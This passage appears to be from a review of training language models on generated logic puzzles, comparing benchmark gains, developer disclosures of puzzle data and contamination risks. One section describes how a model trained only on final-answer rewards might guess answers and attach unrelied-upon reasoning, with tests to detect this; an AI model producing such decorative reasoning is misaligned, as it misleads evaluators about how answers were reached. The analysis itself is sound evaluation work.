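Liu and colleagues trained two base models on SynLogic alone, one with 7 billion parameters on the Easy set and one with 32 billion on the Hard set. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and sampled 16 answers to each puzzle. The larger model's score on its validation puzzles rose from 1.6% to 52.9%.

They also tested the base and instruct versions of each model on six other benchmarks, three in logic and three in maths. MATH 500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, and AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 are competitions. Subtracting the scores gives these differences in points:

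| Test | 7B: gain over base | 7B: gain over instruct | 32B: gain over base | 32B: gain over instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynLogic validation | 41.6 | 35.4 | 51.3 | 40.9 |
| KOR-Bench | 36.5 | 9.5 | 51.3 | 7.5 |
| BBH | 21.3 | 3.8 | 27.4 | 1.3 |
| BBEH | 4.2 | −4.4 | 22.2 | 8.0 |
| MATH 500 | 7.2 | −4.6 | 13.4 | −0.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 25.0 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.7 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 9.6 |

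Comparing the trained models with the base models or the instruct models makes little difference on the library's own puzzles, but it changes the conclusion on the six outside benchmarks. On those, the 7-billion-parameter model gains an average of 17.3 points over the base model but only 1.8 over the instruct model. The larger model gains an average of 23.7 and 4.4 points, respectively.

The base models' scores are a poor guide to how well they reason. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored slightly lower than the 7-billion-parameter one on KOR-Bench (10.9% against 11.6%), on BBEH (3.3% against 3.8%) and on the validation puzzles, though its validation set was harder. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at logic. Probably neither model reliably answers in the format the tests require, so their scores mostly reflect how often they happen to use it. Almost any training with a strict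 answer format will raise those scores.

Comparing the SynLogic models with Alibaba's instruct models doesn't isolate the effect of the puzzles, because Alibaba trained the instruct models on a great deal of other material, including maths. The comparison does show whether a developer who trains a base model on puzzles gets a better model than the chat model anyone can download. The smaller SynLogic model scores 9.5 points higher than the instruct model on KOR-Bench, but lower on MATH 500 and on BBEH, even though SynLogic and BBEH share tasks.

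Liu and colleagues describe the maths results as strong generalization, and say that their models, trained on logic puzzles and no maths, "nearly match or surpass the instruction models". That is accurate, and a respectable result given the training, but some of the margins are tiny. AMC 2023 has 40 problems, so the smaller model's 2.5-point lead is one problem. The larger model's 9.6-point lead on AIME 2024 is about three problems.

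### Puzzles mixed with maths and programming

Liu and colleagues tested what SynLogic adds to maths and programming training by comparing two copies of the same 32-billion-parameter base model. Both were trained on 35,000 maths and 9,000 programming problems, and the second was also trained on 17,000 SynLogic puzzles. The second copy scored 10.1 points higher on BBEH and 6.4 higher on KOR-Bench, but only 1.2 to 2.3 points higher in maths, programming and science. Answer formatting and a weak starting model can't easily explain these differences, because both copies started from the same model and had the same incentive to format their answers.

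The gains in logic are large enough to take seriously, but the others are too small to establish that training on puzzles helps with anything else. GPQA Diamond, the science test, has 198 questions, so the standard error of each score can be as high as 3.5 points, and the two scores differed by only 2.3 points.

The small numbers can be read more favourably, since the second copy's scores in maths and programming didn't fall. If each step drew its examples in proportion to the size of the datasets, about 28% of that copy's practice went into puzzles, and it had correspondingly less practice in those two subjects. A developer could add SynLogic just to improve logic and expect to lose little elsewhere.

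The copy without SynLogic is just as informative, because it shows how much of the improvement in logic doesn't need puzzles at all. These are the scores of all three trained models next to the base model they came from:

| Training | KOR-Bench | BBEH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9% | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| SynLogic only | 62.2% | 25.5% | 19.6% |
| Maths and programming | 58.6% | 18.5% | 34.5% |
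| Maths, programming and SynLogic | 65.0% | 28.6% | 35.8% |

On KOR-Bench, training on maths and programming raised the score by 47.7 points, and training on SynLogic raised it by 51.3. The model trained without SynLogic's puzzles therefore made more than nine-tenths of the same gain. On BBEH the gains were 15.2 and 22.2 points, so it made about two-thirds. These shares are approximate because the runs used different amounts of data, but they suggest that most of the gain over a base model comes from reinforcement learning, whatever the subject, and that puzzles add a smaller gain in logic.

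Transfer from puzzles to maths is weaker. SynLogic alone raised the AIME score by 15.1 points, about half as much as maths and programming did. Puzzle practice clearly helped this base model with competition maths, but training on maths is the better choice when the main aim is a higher maths score. *Reasoning Curriculum* fits this pattern, as it proposes starting with maths to develop basic reasoning skills and only then moving on to other subjects.

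Liu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter base model on about 17,000 maths problems, with and without about 17,000 SynLogic puzzles. After the same number of steps, the two versions had about the same average maths score, but the version trained with puzzles scored nearly 10 points higher on KOR-Bench. A comparable pair of runs with 9,000 programming problems gave a similar result.

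They call the mixture more efficient because the model trained with puzzles scores higher in maths after seeing the same number of maths problems. But half of the mixture is puzzles, so by the time that model has seen 10,000 maths problems, it has also practised on about 10,000 puzzles and had roughly twice as much training as the model trained only on maths. After equal amounts of training, the two models score the same in maths. Puzzles can apparently replace some maths problems when a developer is short of good ones, but they don't improve maths results when the shortage is of computing power.

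### Starting from a model that already reasons well

The rival explanations so far are most plausible when the starting model is weak or its answers are badly formatted. Experiments with strong starting models are therefore more informative, and Enigmata and RLVE each report one.

Chen and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Enigmata and report that it overtook o1 and o3-mini on Enigmata-Eval. The Qwen model's training and test puzzles came from the same generators, and the test set was the version whose faults Xu and colleagues later corrected. The same model scored 32.8% on ARC-AGI, which tests inferring rules from grids, but only 0.6% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI 2.

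Chen and colleagues then added Enigmata's puzzles to the training of Seed1.5-Thinking, ByteDance's own reasoning model, which has 200 billion parameters and uses about 20 billion at a time. They report better results on AIME, on a harder set of maths problems called BeyondAIME, and on GPQA Diamond. This is some of the most interesting evidence for transfer from puzzles, because Seed1.5-Thinking isn't a Qwen model and could already answer such questions well and in the right form, so the gain can't come from basic formatting. The result is hard for outsiders to check, because repeating it would take both ByteDance's model and its other training data. With tests as small as AIME, showing that the difference was more than luck would take several training runs with and without the puzzles.

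Zeng and colleagues, who built the 400-task suite RLVE-Gym, started from one of the strongest reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters, which could already format its answers. Training on all 400 tasks raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing its original training instead raised the average by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computing power. This comparison doesn't show that puzzles in particular were responsible, since the model may have learned all it could from its original data, and any new material might have helped.

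They also varied the number of training tasks and tested the resulting models on tasks that none of them had trained on. Models trained on more tasks consistently did better. This trend is harder to attribute to learning the answer format than a single gain would be, because a model can learn where to put its answer from a handful of tasks. If that were all it learned, adding hundreds more should make little difference.

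Two explanations still fit the trend. Practising many kinds of puzzle may teach the model more general methods, or a bigger collection may be more likely to contain something close to each test task. Suppose every held-out task has exactly one close relative among 350 candidate training tasks. A random selection of 16 tasks will include that relative about 5% of the time, and a selection of 256 will include it 73% of the time. Scores on held-out tasks would then rise steadily as the selection grew, even if training on a task helped only with that task and its close relatives. Comparing the gains on held-out tasks with and without a close relative in the training set would show which explanation is right. Equal gains would be strong evidence that the model had learned general methods.

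### Whether a better score means better reasoning

All of these experiments reward and measure the final answer, but Liu and colleagues also looked for changes in the reasoning that led to it. During training on SynLogic, the models' responses grew longer, to an average of about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) for the smaller model and 4,000 for the larger one. A growing share of responses also contained phrases such as "recheck" or "try again", which they take as a sign that reflection emerged in training.

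Longer, more careful work could plausibly help puzzle gains transfer, since trying a possibility and backing out of it is as useful in competition maths as in Sudoku. But counting phrases like "let me check again" is a weak way to detect such work, because a model can write the phrase and then repeat the same line, or check an answer it would have given anyway.

The 2026 paper *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* examines this gap in models trained on Reasoning Gym tasks, and its title states its conclusion. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, as in all three libraries. Roughly, written reasoning is verifiable if a reader can follow it to the answer, and causally important if the model would have answered differently without it. A verifier that checks only the answer gives the same reward to a careful deduction, a lucky guess after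 a page of irrelevant text, and a memorised pattern with an explanation attached.

Small knights-and-knaves puzzles have four possible answers. A model might learn to pick the most likely one from the wording of the statements, then write out a case analysis only because its training favoured long responses. Its accuracy would rise, and its responses would look more thoughtful. On a different kind of puzzle, the pattern in the wording would be useless, and the case analysis would not help because the model had never relied on it.

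An evaluator who can control what the model writes can test whether its answers depend on its written reasoning. One method is to cut the reasoning off halfway, make the model answer at once, and see how often the answer changes. Another is to insert a mistake, such as calling a truthful character a liar, and see whether the final answer changes to match. If the model gives the right answer regardless, the written steps didn't produce it. Running these tests before and after training would show whether the model had come to depend more on its reasoning, which the benchmark scores can't measure.

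## Finding out which models were trained on these puzzles

The researchers in these experiments trained the models themselves, so they knew what was in the training data. Someone testing another developer's model has to find out, and the best evidence is the developer's technical report on it. In such reports, NVIDIA confirms that it trained a model on Reasoning Gym and MiniMax confirms that it trained one on SynLogic, but both companies give few details about the puzzles.

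### What developers disclose

Nemotron 3 Super is a 120-billion-parameter open model from the chip maker NVIDIA. Its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), lists Reasoning Gym among the model's reinforcement-learning data, alongside maths, code and safety. The one-sentence entry doesn't name any of the library's 102 tasks or give the settings, the seeds or the number of puzzles, so it's unclear how many of the tasks the model practised on.

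Across the whole training stage, NVIDIA used 37 datasets, and at each step the model generated 16 answers to each of 256 prompts. If Reasoning Gym was one of the 37 and all had equal shares, about seven prompts per step would have come from it, but the real share could be much larger or smaller. Before this stage, NVIDIA also removed prompts that the model consistently answered correctly. That would have removed many easy puzzles, so even a full list of tasks and settings wouldn't show exactly which puzzles the model was trained on.

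NVIDIA's report doesn't include Reasoning Gym in its benchmark table, so training on the library doesn't give the model an advantage in NVIDIA's own comparison. But a comparison would be unfair if someone else tested the model on Reasoning Gym against a model that had never trained on it.

It is less clear whether later Nemotron models were trained on the same puzzles. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA describes "refreshing" the reinforcement-learning data. The list of subjects includes "inductive and transductive reasoning", which could describe several Reasoning Gym tasks, but it doesn't name a library. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes another refresh. Refreshing could mean adding data, replacing it or both, so we can't assume that Super's training history applies to its successors.

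Developers can be more specific. In the October report, NVIDIA describes an environment for financial research, names the benchmark whose skills the environment targets, and explains that the model has the same tools in training and evaluation. Readers can then tell what kind of training preceded a score on that benchmark. A similar paragraph on puzzles would answer most of an evaluator's questions.

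SynLogic's use in training is somewhat better documented. MiniMax, whose staff co-wrote the SynLogic paper, reports in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that it used the library to generate about 53,000 puzzles for reinforcement learning. These made up about a third of the examples. The rest were nearly 50,000 maths problems, 30,000 programming problems, 25,000 general questions and several thousand software tasks.

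MiniMax also says it set the upper limit on difficulty by the same rule the library uses, and the lower limit by how often an earlier MiniMax model solved the puzzles. The developers raised the difficulty later in training as the model improved. But they name only two of the 41 tasks, ciphers and Sudoku, and give no seeds.

Liu and colleagues released a public version of SynLogic with only 35 tasks. Unless the two papers count tasks differently, MiniMax-M1 trained on at least six that outsiders can't inspect. An evaluator who writes a new kind of puzzle to test the model could pick one of those without knowing it.

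The evidence for ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking is weaker. According to the abstract of *Enigmata*, a version of the model was trained on the library's puzzles. The version ByteDance released may not have been, since developers often try out data in experiments without using it in the finished model.

### Lists of users are only leads

In Reasoning Gym's package description, Stojanovski and colleagues list projects that use the library. A copy from May 2026 has 13 entries, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, ProRL and BroRL, and Meta's OptimalThinkingBench. The list doesn't distinguish training from testing. The titles of ProRL and BroRL describe ways to extend reinforcement learning, which suggests training, while OptimalThinkingBench's title is about evaluating models that think too much or too little. But recording a model as trained on the library requires a statement about the training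 data in the project's own paper.

Another entry, Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2, is an open dataset of reasoning examples. If it contains Reasoning Gym puzzles, a developer could train on them without installing or naming the library. Searching a technical report for dataset names as well as the library's name is therefore worthwhile.

Another lead is *NeMo Gym*, the software NVIDIA used to train Nemotron 3 Super. It connects to Reasoning Gym, but it runs evaluations as well as training. An entry in its catalogue of environments shows that developers could train on an environment, not that a particular model did. The catalogue has separate columns for training and validation data. GPQA Diamond, a science test, has a tick under training and none under validation, although its description says it is for evaluation. The tick may only reflect how someone labelled a file. A dash in the dataset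 column can mean either that NVIDIA hasn't released the data or that a script generates it.

### Papers that use Reasoning Gym as a test

*AIPO* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method in which a model can get help from other models during training. The paper uses 34,000 maths and science questions for training and Reasoning Gym only for testing. It includes the test code, which generates ten puzzles for each of 27 configurations of 19 tasks. Anyone with the same version of the library can regenerate all 270 puzzles, but the code doesn't specify the version, which matters wherever it relies on the library's default settings.

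All 27 configurations use seed 42. Stojanovski and colleagues also use 42 in the examples in their package description, so a developer who adapts those examples for training may well use it too. Four of the configurations, including Sudoku and Futoshiki, leave every difficulty setting at its default. A training set generated with the same seed and defaults would probably contain the exact 40 test puzzles from these four configurations. A large random number would be a safer seed for a test.

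In their account of the evaluation, Liu, Luo and colleagues don't report checking what their starting models had already been trained on. They started from versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, both released in September 2024, and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Reasoning Gym's paper came out in May 2025, so these models are very unlikely to have trained on the library, though their training data may have included Sudoku or zebra puzzles from other sources.

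The best way to rule out that a model was trained on a library is to compare the model's release date with the date the library's code first became available, which may be earlier than the paper. This doesn't work for models from the library's own makers, who had the code before its release.

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, one of the models used to help with training, was released in July 2025, late enough that it could have been trained on Reasoning Gym. But it was used only for maths and science questions, so any puzzle training it had probably had little effect on the model being trained.

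The problem is harder for a benchmark that ranks many models, because a single model trained on similar puzzles can change the order. Anyone who relies on OptimalThinkingBench should find out which Reasoning Gym tasks it uses and check the training history of each ranked model.

### The public record in October 2026

This table omits models that the libraries' makers trained for their own experiments, except Seed1.5-Thinking, which shares its name with a ByteDance release.

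| Model or paper | Library | Use | Disclosure of tasks, settings and seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Reasoning Gym | Training | Library named; no tasks, settings or seeds |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Not established | Not established | Subjects include "inductive and transductive reasoning"; no library named in that list |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Not established | Not established | Refreshed data; use of Reasoning Gym unconfirmed |
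| ProRL and BroRL | Reasoning Gym | Probably training | No details in the library's list of users |
| *MiniMax-M1* | SynLogic | Training | 41 tasks, two of them named; rules for difficulty; no seeds |
| Seed1.5-Thinking, as trained for *Enigmata* | Enigmata | Training | Use of the puzzles stated; use in the released model unconfirmed |
| *Sequential Beats Joint* | Reasoning Gym | Training and test | Three tasks; seed 1 for training, seed 42 for testing |
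| *AIPO*, by Liu, Luo and colleagues | Reasoning Gym | Test | 19 tasks in 27 configurations; settings that differ from the defaults; seed 42 |
| OptimalThinkingBench | Reasoning Gym | Probably test | No details in the library's list of users |

The two papers that disclose the most are research papers on training methods. They list their tasks and seeds in only a few lines, so a lack of space probably doesn't explain why the larger models' reports give so little detail.

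### Practice that the record can't show

A model missing from the table may still have trained on these puzzles. Companies that sell access to closed models rarely list their training tasks, and a competent programmer can write a generator for a classic puzzle such as Sudoku in an afternoon. A developer could therefore truthfully say that a model had never trained on Reasoning Gym, even if it had trained on many Sudoku puzzles from the company's own generator.

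A model can also get similar practice earlier in training. NVIDIA's pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Super includes synthetic logic problems that the model has to solve with truth tables, which list every combination of true and false. Checking every combination can also solve any knights-and-knaves puzzle, so the model would have had some preparation for them even if NVIDIA had never used Reasoning Gym.

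The usual precautions against leaked test questions don't help much here. For one of Super's programming datasets, NVIDIA deleted exact matches with several benchmarks and anything that scored above 0.8 for similarity to a benchmark problem. MiniMax removed possible benchmark questions from its maths data in a similar way. But two Sudoku prompts from the same template share nearly all their words, so a similarity filter would probably delete either the whole task or none of it, depending on how strict it is.

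Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, makes a model's training history harder to trace. NVIDIA prepared data for Nemotron 3 Super using output from at least six other developers' models, including MiniMax-M2 and M2.5. The report on the earlier MiniMax-M1 doesn't show whether these two models were also trained on SynLogic. Even if they were, NVIDIA used them for web searches and programming sessions, so Super probably learned little about puzzles from them. Distillation would pass on much more if the prompts were puzzles.

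The method that NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Ultra shows how this could happen without a puzzle verifier. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models as teachers. The student model writes an answer, and the teacher for that subject assigns a probability to each token y_t in it, given the prompt and the text so far. The training signal for each token is roughly

A_t = log p_teacher(y_t) − log p_student(y_t).

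If the teacher gives a token a probability of 80% and the student gives it 20%, the signal is log 4, or about 1.39, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives the token a lower probability than the student does, the signal is negative. With a Sudoku prompt and a teacher that had trained on Sudoku, the student would learn the teacher's way of solving the puzzle, one token at a time.

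*Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives no evidence that NVIDIA used a teacher in this way for puzzles. But the example shows that a developer's statement about its own reinforcement-learning data doesn't cover a model's full training history. An evaluator also needs to know what the teachers trained on and which prompts the student received.

### Why a suspicious score is weak evidence

When there is no record of what a model was trained on, an evaluator may try to infer it from scores. If a model solves 85% of a library's puzzles but only 60% of unfamiliar puzzles that are equally hard, it may have trained on the library. But it is difficult to show that the two sets are equally hard. Almost any model will have an advantage on Sudoku over a newly invented puzzle, because Sudoku appears in newspapers and on many websites. The models that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested did far better on familiar riddles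 than on altered ones, presumably without having trained on a generator.

Running the same comparison on a model too old to have trained on the library gives a baseline. If the older model scores 65% on the library's puzzles and 55% on the unfamiliar ones, ten points of the newer model's 25-point gap would be expected even without training on the library. The other 15 could come from training on the library, from training on similar puzzles from a private generator, or from a general improvement that helps more with the library's puzzles.

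The *AIPO* results include a case where comparing puzzle and maths scores would wrongly suggest that a model was trained on the puzzles. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 28.6% on the Reasoning Gym test and 29.9% on AIME 2024, while the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 scored 19.5% and 76.9%. The older model's puzzle score is high relative to its maths score, but the model came out before the library. The newer model may have run into the limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, or it may have given answers in a form that the verifiers didn't recognise.

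A sudden improvement from one version of a model to the next is no more reliable. Liu, Luo and colleagues trained models with ordinary GRPO on maths and science alone, and the puzzle scores still rose:

- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 9.6% to 14.5%.
- The small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from 3.3% to 13.5%.
- Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 0.2% to 3.6%.

Llama's starting score is lower than guessing should produce. Ten of the 270 puzzles are from the acre task, which has three possible answers, so guessing on those alone would give an overall score of about 1.2%. Llama probably didn't format its answers correctly, and some of its improvement may come from better formatting. Someone who saw only that DeepSeek's small model had quadrupled its puzzle score might well conclude that it had been trained on puzzles.

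Generating fresh puzzles doesn't solve the problem, because a model that has trained on the generator will find them just as familiar.

Mistakes that match a library's known faults are more specific evidence. If a model often answers "no solution" to a fifteen-puzzle board that is two moves from being solved, or uses Python's // operator in Game24, it may have learned this from the original Enigmata programs. But a model may also answer "no solution" because it failed to find one, and a model that writes a lot of code might use // anyway, so older models are needed as a comparison here too. The absence of such mistakes is only weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the library's puzzles, because the developer may have corrected the faults before training.

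Even a sign that is twice as common among trained models is only weak evidence of training. Suppose half of all models have trained on a library, and a large gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar puzzles appears in 80% of those models and 40% of the others. A model with a large gap then has a 67% chance of having trained on the library, compared with 50% before the test. These rates are invented, but researchers could measure real ones by training copies of an open model with and without the library and giving both the same tests. Without such measurements, a large gap is a good reason to ask the developer about the training data, but it isn't enough to record the model as trained on the library.

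## Reading a reported score when the training history differs or is unknown

People use a puzzle score to support three different claims about a model:

- it solves these puzzles at these settings;
- it can learn to solve them;
- it reasons well in general.

The claim that the model solves the puzzles doesn't depend on its training history. If the verifier works and the instances are new, a model that scores 60% solves about 60% of such puzzles, whatever it trained on. The other two claims depend heavily on the history, which developers often leave out or describe only in part.

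### A procedure for four training histories

A reader can interpret a score in four steps:

1. For each model, work out which training histories the technical reports and release dates leave open. Do this task by task where possible, because a model may have practised Sudoku but not ciphers.
2. Look up what each of those histories allows in the table below.
3. If several histories remain possible, keep only the conclusions that hold under all of them.
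4. Before concluding that one model reasons better than another, compare them on a test that neither trained for.

| Training history | It solves these puzzles at these settings | It can learn them | It reasons well in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known training on such puzzles | Yes | Not tested | Some support, more if the tasks are varied |
| Same generators | Yes | Yes, if it scored much lower before training | No support from this score alone |
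| Similar puzzles from elsewhere | Yes | In part: its practice may have carried over to another program's puzzles | Some support from the tasks it hadn't practised |
| Unknown | Yes | Can't tell | Can't tell |

**No known training.** OpenAI released o3-mini about four months before the Reasoning Gym paper came out, and the model isn't known to have trained on the library's tasks. It scored 63.5% on the hard settings, across about 100 varied tasks. If it hadn't practised these tasks, it would probably also do fairly well on other short reasoning problems. But OpenAI doesn't publish its training tasks, so we can't rule out that it had practised them.

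Newly written puzzles offer a firmer guarantee that a model hasn't seen the test questions in training. For *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 23,777 puzzles that people had posted on the website Puzzling Stack Exchange, 254 of which appeared after the training cutoff of six of the nine models they tested. Those six may still have trained on older puzzles from the same site, but that probably helps less than practice on a generator does, because a riddle or cipher that a person invents often depends on a trick that other puzzles don't share.

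**Same generators.** *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes 37,000 training puzzles and 9,600 validation puzzles from the same 96 Reasoning Gym tasks, with the library's verifiers scoring both. A high validation score would show that the training taught the model these tasks. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes adapting 29 tasks from SynLogic, with about 11,600 problems and their verifiers. If someone tests the INTELLECT-3 model on SynLogic, its scores on those tasks belong in this row too.

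Scores on puzzles from the generators used in training are well suited to comparing training methods. Xu and colleagues trained eight copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, with their parallel method and eight with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same Enigmata puzzles and training time for both groups. When they deliberately started from poor training settings, the ordinary runs averaged 40.9% on the test and the parallel runs 76.4%. The ordinary run that did best in validation scored 45.9% on the test, while the parallel run that did worst scored 75.8%. Since all the models had the same history, practice on the generators can't explain the gap. The result shows that the parallel method works much better on these puzzles when the settings are poor, but it doesn't show how the trained models compare with one that never trained on Enigmata.

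**Similar puzzles from elsewhere.** *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) introduces GURU, a training collection with its own zebra puzzles, ordering puzzles with up to 50 objects, and graph path-finding puzzles. A model trained on GURU has an advantage on Reasoning Gym's zebra puzzles, even though the wording and answer format differ. GURU doesn't train it on Rubik's cubes, so an overall average would mix tasks that resemble its training with tasks that don't.

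Suppose a new closed model whose training history is unknown scores 90% on Reasoning Gym. The score is good evidence that the model can solve those puzzles, but weak evidence that it can plan deliveries, because it may have trained on the same generators. A low score is more informative. If a model answers in the right format, has enough tokens to finish, and still solves only 5% of the Sudoku puzzles, it is bad at Sudoku whether or not it trained on such puzzles.

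A model that trained on a generator's puzzles should have an advantage on them, so if it beats a model that didn't, that is weak evidence that it reasons better. If it loses, that is much stronger evidence that the other model reasons better.

### SynLogic-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B

Liu and colleagues compared SynLogic-32B, which they had trained on SynLogic alone, with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. These are the scores:

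| Test | SynLogic-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SynLogic-32B's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynLogic-Hard validation | 52.9% | 33.0% | 19.9 |
| BBEH | 25.5% | 19.2% | 6.3 |
| BBH | 85.8% | 88.3% | −2.5 |
| KOR-Bench | 62.2% | 66.6% | −4.4 |
| MATH 500 | 82.0% | 94.3% | −12.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 57.5% | 85.0% | −27.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 19.6% | 72.6% | −53.0 |

SynLogic-32B belongs in the "same generators" row. R1-Distill can't have trained on SynLogic, which came out four months later, but it has had some indirect practice on similar puzzles. It was distilled from R1, whose reinforcement learning data included ciphers, zebra puzzles and the 24 game, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). How much of that practice carried over depends on how many of R1-Distill's own training prompts were puzzles.

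The 19.9-point lead on the validation set is far too large to be chance, so SynLogic-32B does solve more of SynLogic's puzzles than R1-Distill. Since the base model scored 1.6%, the result also shows that a model of this size can learn them. It doesn't show that R1-Distill would do worse after the same training. Liu and colleagues could test that by training R1-Distill on SynLogic for the same number of steps.

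The BBEH result that Liu and colleagues feature prominently in their abstract is not fully independent confirmation, because SynLogic shares tasks with BBEH. Their model trained only on maths and programming scored about the same as R1-Distill, so the puzzles probably account for the lead over R1-Distill, though it may come mainly from practice on the shared tasks.

KOR-Bench is more informative because SynLogic-32B scored lower than R1-Distill there, even though SynLogic also borrows from it. The margin is uncertain, however. Chen and colleagues tested R1-Distill on KOR-Bench for the Enigmata paper and got 63.5% instead of 66.6%, which would put it only 1.3 points ahead of SynLogic-32B. This difference of about three points between two laboratories testing the same model is a good reason to compare only scores from the same evaluation. R1-Distill leads on either figure, so KOR-Bench gives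 no support to the idea that SynLogic-32B reasons better.

On AIME, SynLogic-32B solved about six of the 30 problems on average and R1-Distill about 22. This is not a fair test of SynLogic as a dataset, because SynLogic-32B trained on no maths, while maths was one of the main subjects in R1's reinforcement learning. AIME favours R1-Distill in the same way that the validation set favours SynLogic-32B. But the result matters to anyone choosing between the finished models, because it shows that SynLogic-32B is not better at every kind of reasoning.

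Liu and colleagues say that the BBEH result establishes SynLogic as "the state-of-the-art open-source dataset for logical reasoning". The scores support only the narrower claim that training on SynLogic makes a model much better at SynLogic's puzzles and somewhat better at a benchmark that shares tasks with them. Of these two models, R1-Distill is probably the better choice for unfamiliar reasoning problems.

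### Enigmata's claim to surpass o1 and o3-mini

According to Chen and colleagues, their 32-billion-parameter model "consistently surpasses o3-mini-high and o1" on puzzle benchmarks such as Enigmata-Eval and ARC-AGI. These are the scores from their paper:

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Enigmata | o3-mini (high) | o1 | o4-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata-Eval | 62.6% | 59.9% | 54.9% | 65.1% |
| ARC-AGI 1 | 32.8% | 25.8% | 29.0% | 54.7% |
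| ARC-AGI 2 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| KOR-Bench | 65.0% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 72.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 60.6% | 87.3% | 74.3% | 93.4% |

In the table of results, the Enigmata model beats o1 and o3-mini on the top three tests and loses to both on the other two. Its training data included Enigmata's own puzzles and the public training sets of ARC-AGI 1 and 2. Chen and colleagues label the top three tests "in-domain" and KOR-Bench "out-of-domain" in the table, which is clearer about this difference than their abstract.

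On Enigmata-Eval, the Enigmata model solves slightly more puzzles than o3-mini and considerably more than o1. With 4,758 puzzles, its 2.7-point lead over o3-mini is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead is small enough that the faults Xu and colleagues later corrected could matter. The Enigmata model scored 90.2% on logic puzzles, against 74.3% for o3-mini and 60.1% for o1, but both of those models scored higher than it did on graph and grid puzzles, and o1 also scored higher on code-breaking.

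The difference between 0.6% and 0.4% on ARC-AGI 2 is too small to support a conclusion. Chen and colleagues tested each task four times. If they used the public evaluation set, which has 120 tasks, 0.6% is three correct answers out of 480 and 0.4% is two.

The Enigmata model lost on all five tests to o4-mini, which has no known training on Enigmata. The tests included puzzles that the Enigmata model had practised, which should have given it an advantage, so its loss to o4-mini is much stronger evidence than its win over o1 about which model reasons better.

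### Whether training destroys a score's meaning

Some people would call the Enigmata model's score of 62.6% worthless because the model trained for the test, while others would reply that it still had to solve the puzzles. Both arguments have reasonable premises.

The case that training destroys the score's value goes as follows:

1. Evaluators are rarely interested in the puzzles themselves. They use them as a sample of a much wider range of reasoning problems.
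2. A sample is a good guide to the rest only if nobody has given it special treatment.
3. Training on the generators gives these tasks special treatment, and it can raise the score without improving the model's reasoning elsewhere to the same extent.
4. The score is therefore no longer a good guide to the wider ability.

The case that the value survives has premises of its own:

1. A program has checked that the answers are correct.
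2. The instances are new, so the model can't have memorised their answers.
3. Evaluators can raise the difficulty beyond anything the model trained on.
4. A high score is therefore still evidence of real reasoning.

Someone could accept the premises of both arguments. Suppose a teacher drills a class on 40 words from a dictionary, then tests those 40 to estimate how many words the class knows. The students know the 40 words and can use them in sentences they have never seen, but the teacher can no longer use the test to estimate how many other words they know. Likewise, both sides can agree that a model trained on Sudoku solves new Sudoku puzzles. They disagree about whether its Sudoku score is evidence of how well it would handle scheduling, law or a puzzle with unfamiliar rules.

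Chen and colleagues report scores for 12 models that they hadn't trained on Enigmata. Among these, models that score higher on Enigmata-Eval nearly always score higher on KOR-Bench too (the correlation is 0.95). Each additional 10 points on Enigmata-Eval goes with about 3.3 more points on KOR-Bench.

On this pattern, a model that scores 62.6% on Enigmata-Eval should score about 72% on KOR-Bench. The Enigmata model, which was trained on Enigmata puzzles, had that Enigmata-Eval score but got only 65.0% on KOR-Bench, which is what the pattern predicts for a model with about 42% on Enigmata-Eval. This estimate is rough because it rests on a dozen models, some of which, including DeepSeek-R1, had been trained on similar puzzles.

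However, the figures don't show that training makes the score worthless. Chen and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which scored 12.6% on Enigmata-Eval and 54.7% on KOR-Bench. Training raised the first score by 50 points and the second by 10.3. Among the other models, a 50-point difference on Enigmata-Eval goes with a difference of about 16.5 points on KOR-Bench, so the trained model's KOR-Bench gain was a little over 60% of the gain that pattern predicts. Some of its gain may have come from the maths problems and ARC-AGI puzzles in its training.

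A reader also can't correct for training by applying the same discount to every model, because the effect depends on the training method. Chen and colleagues compared two schedules, one that mixed all the data from the start and one that introduced Enigmata's puzzles only in a second stage. When they left three tasks out of the initial fine-tuning, the two-stage model scored 56.1% on Enigmata-Eval and the mixed one 46.7%. On KOR-Bench, whose puzzles were less familiar, the two-stage model did worse, scoring 51.6% to the mixed model's 56.7%.

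They also varied the amount of Enigmata data in the second stage. More data kept raising the score on Enigmata-Eval, but past a certain point it also made the model forget some of what it had learned earlier and slightly lowered its results outside the library.

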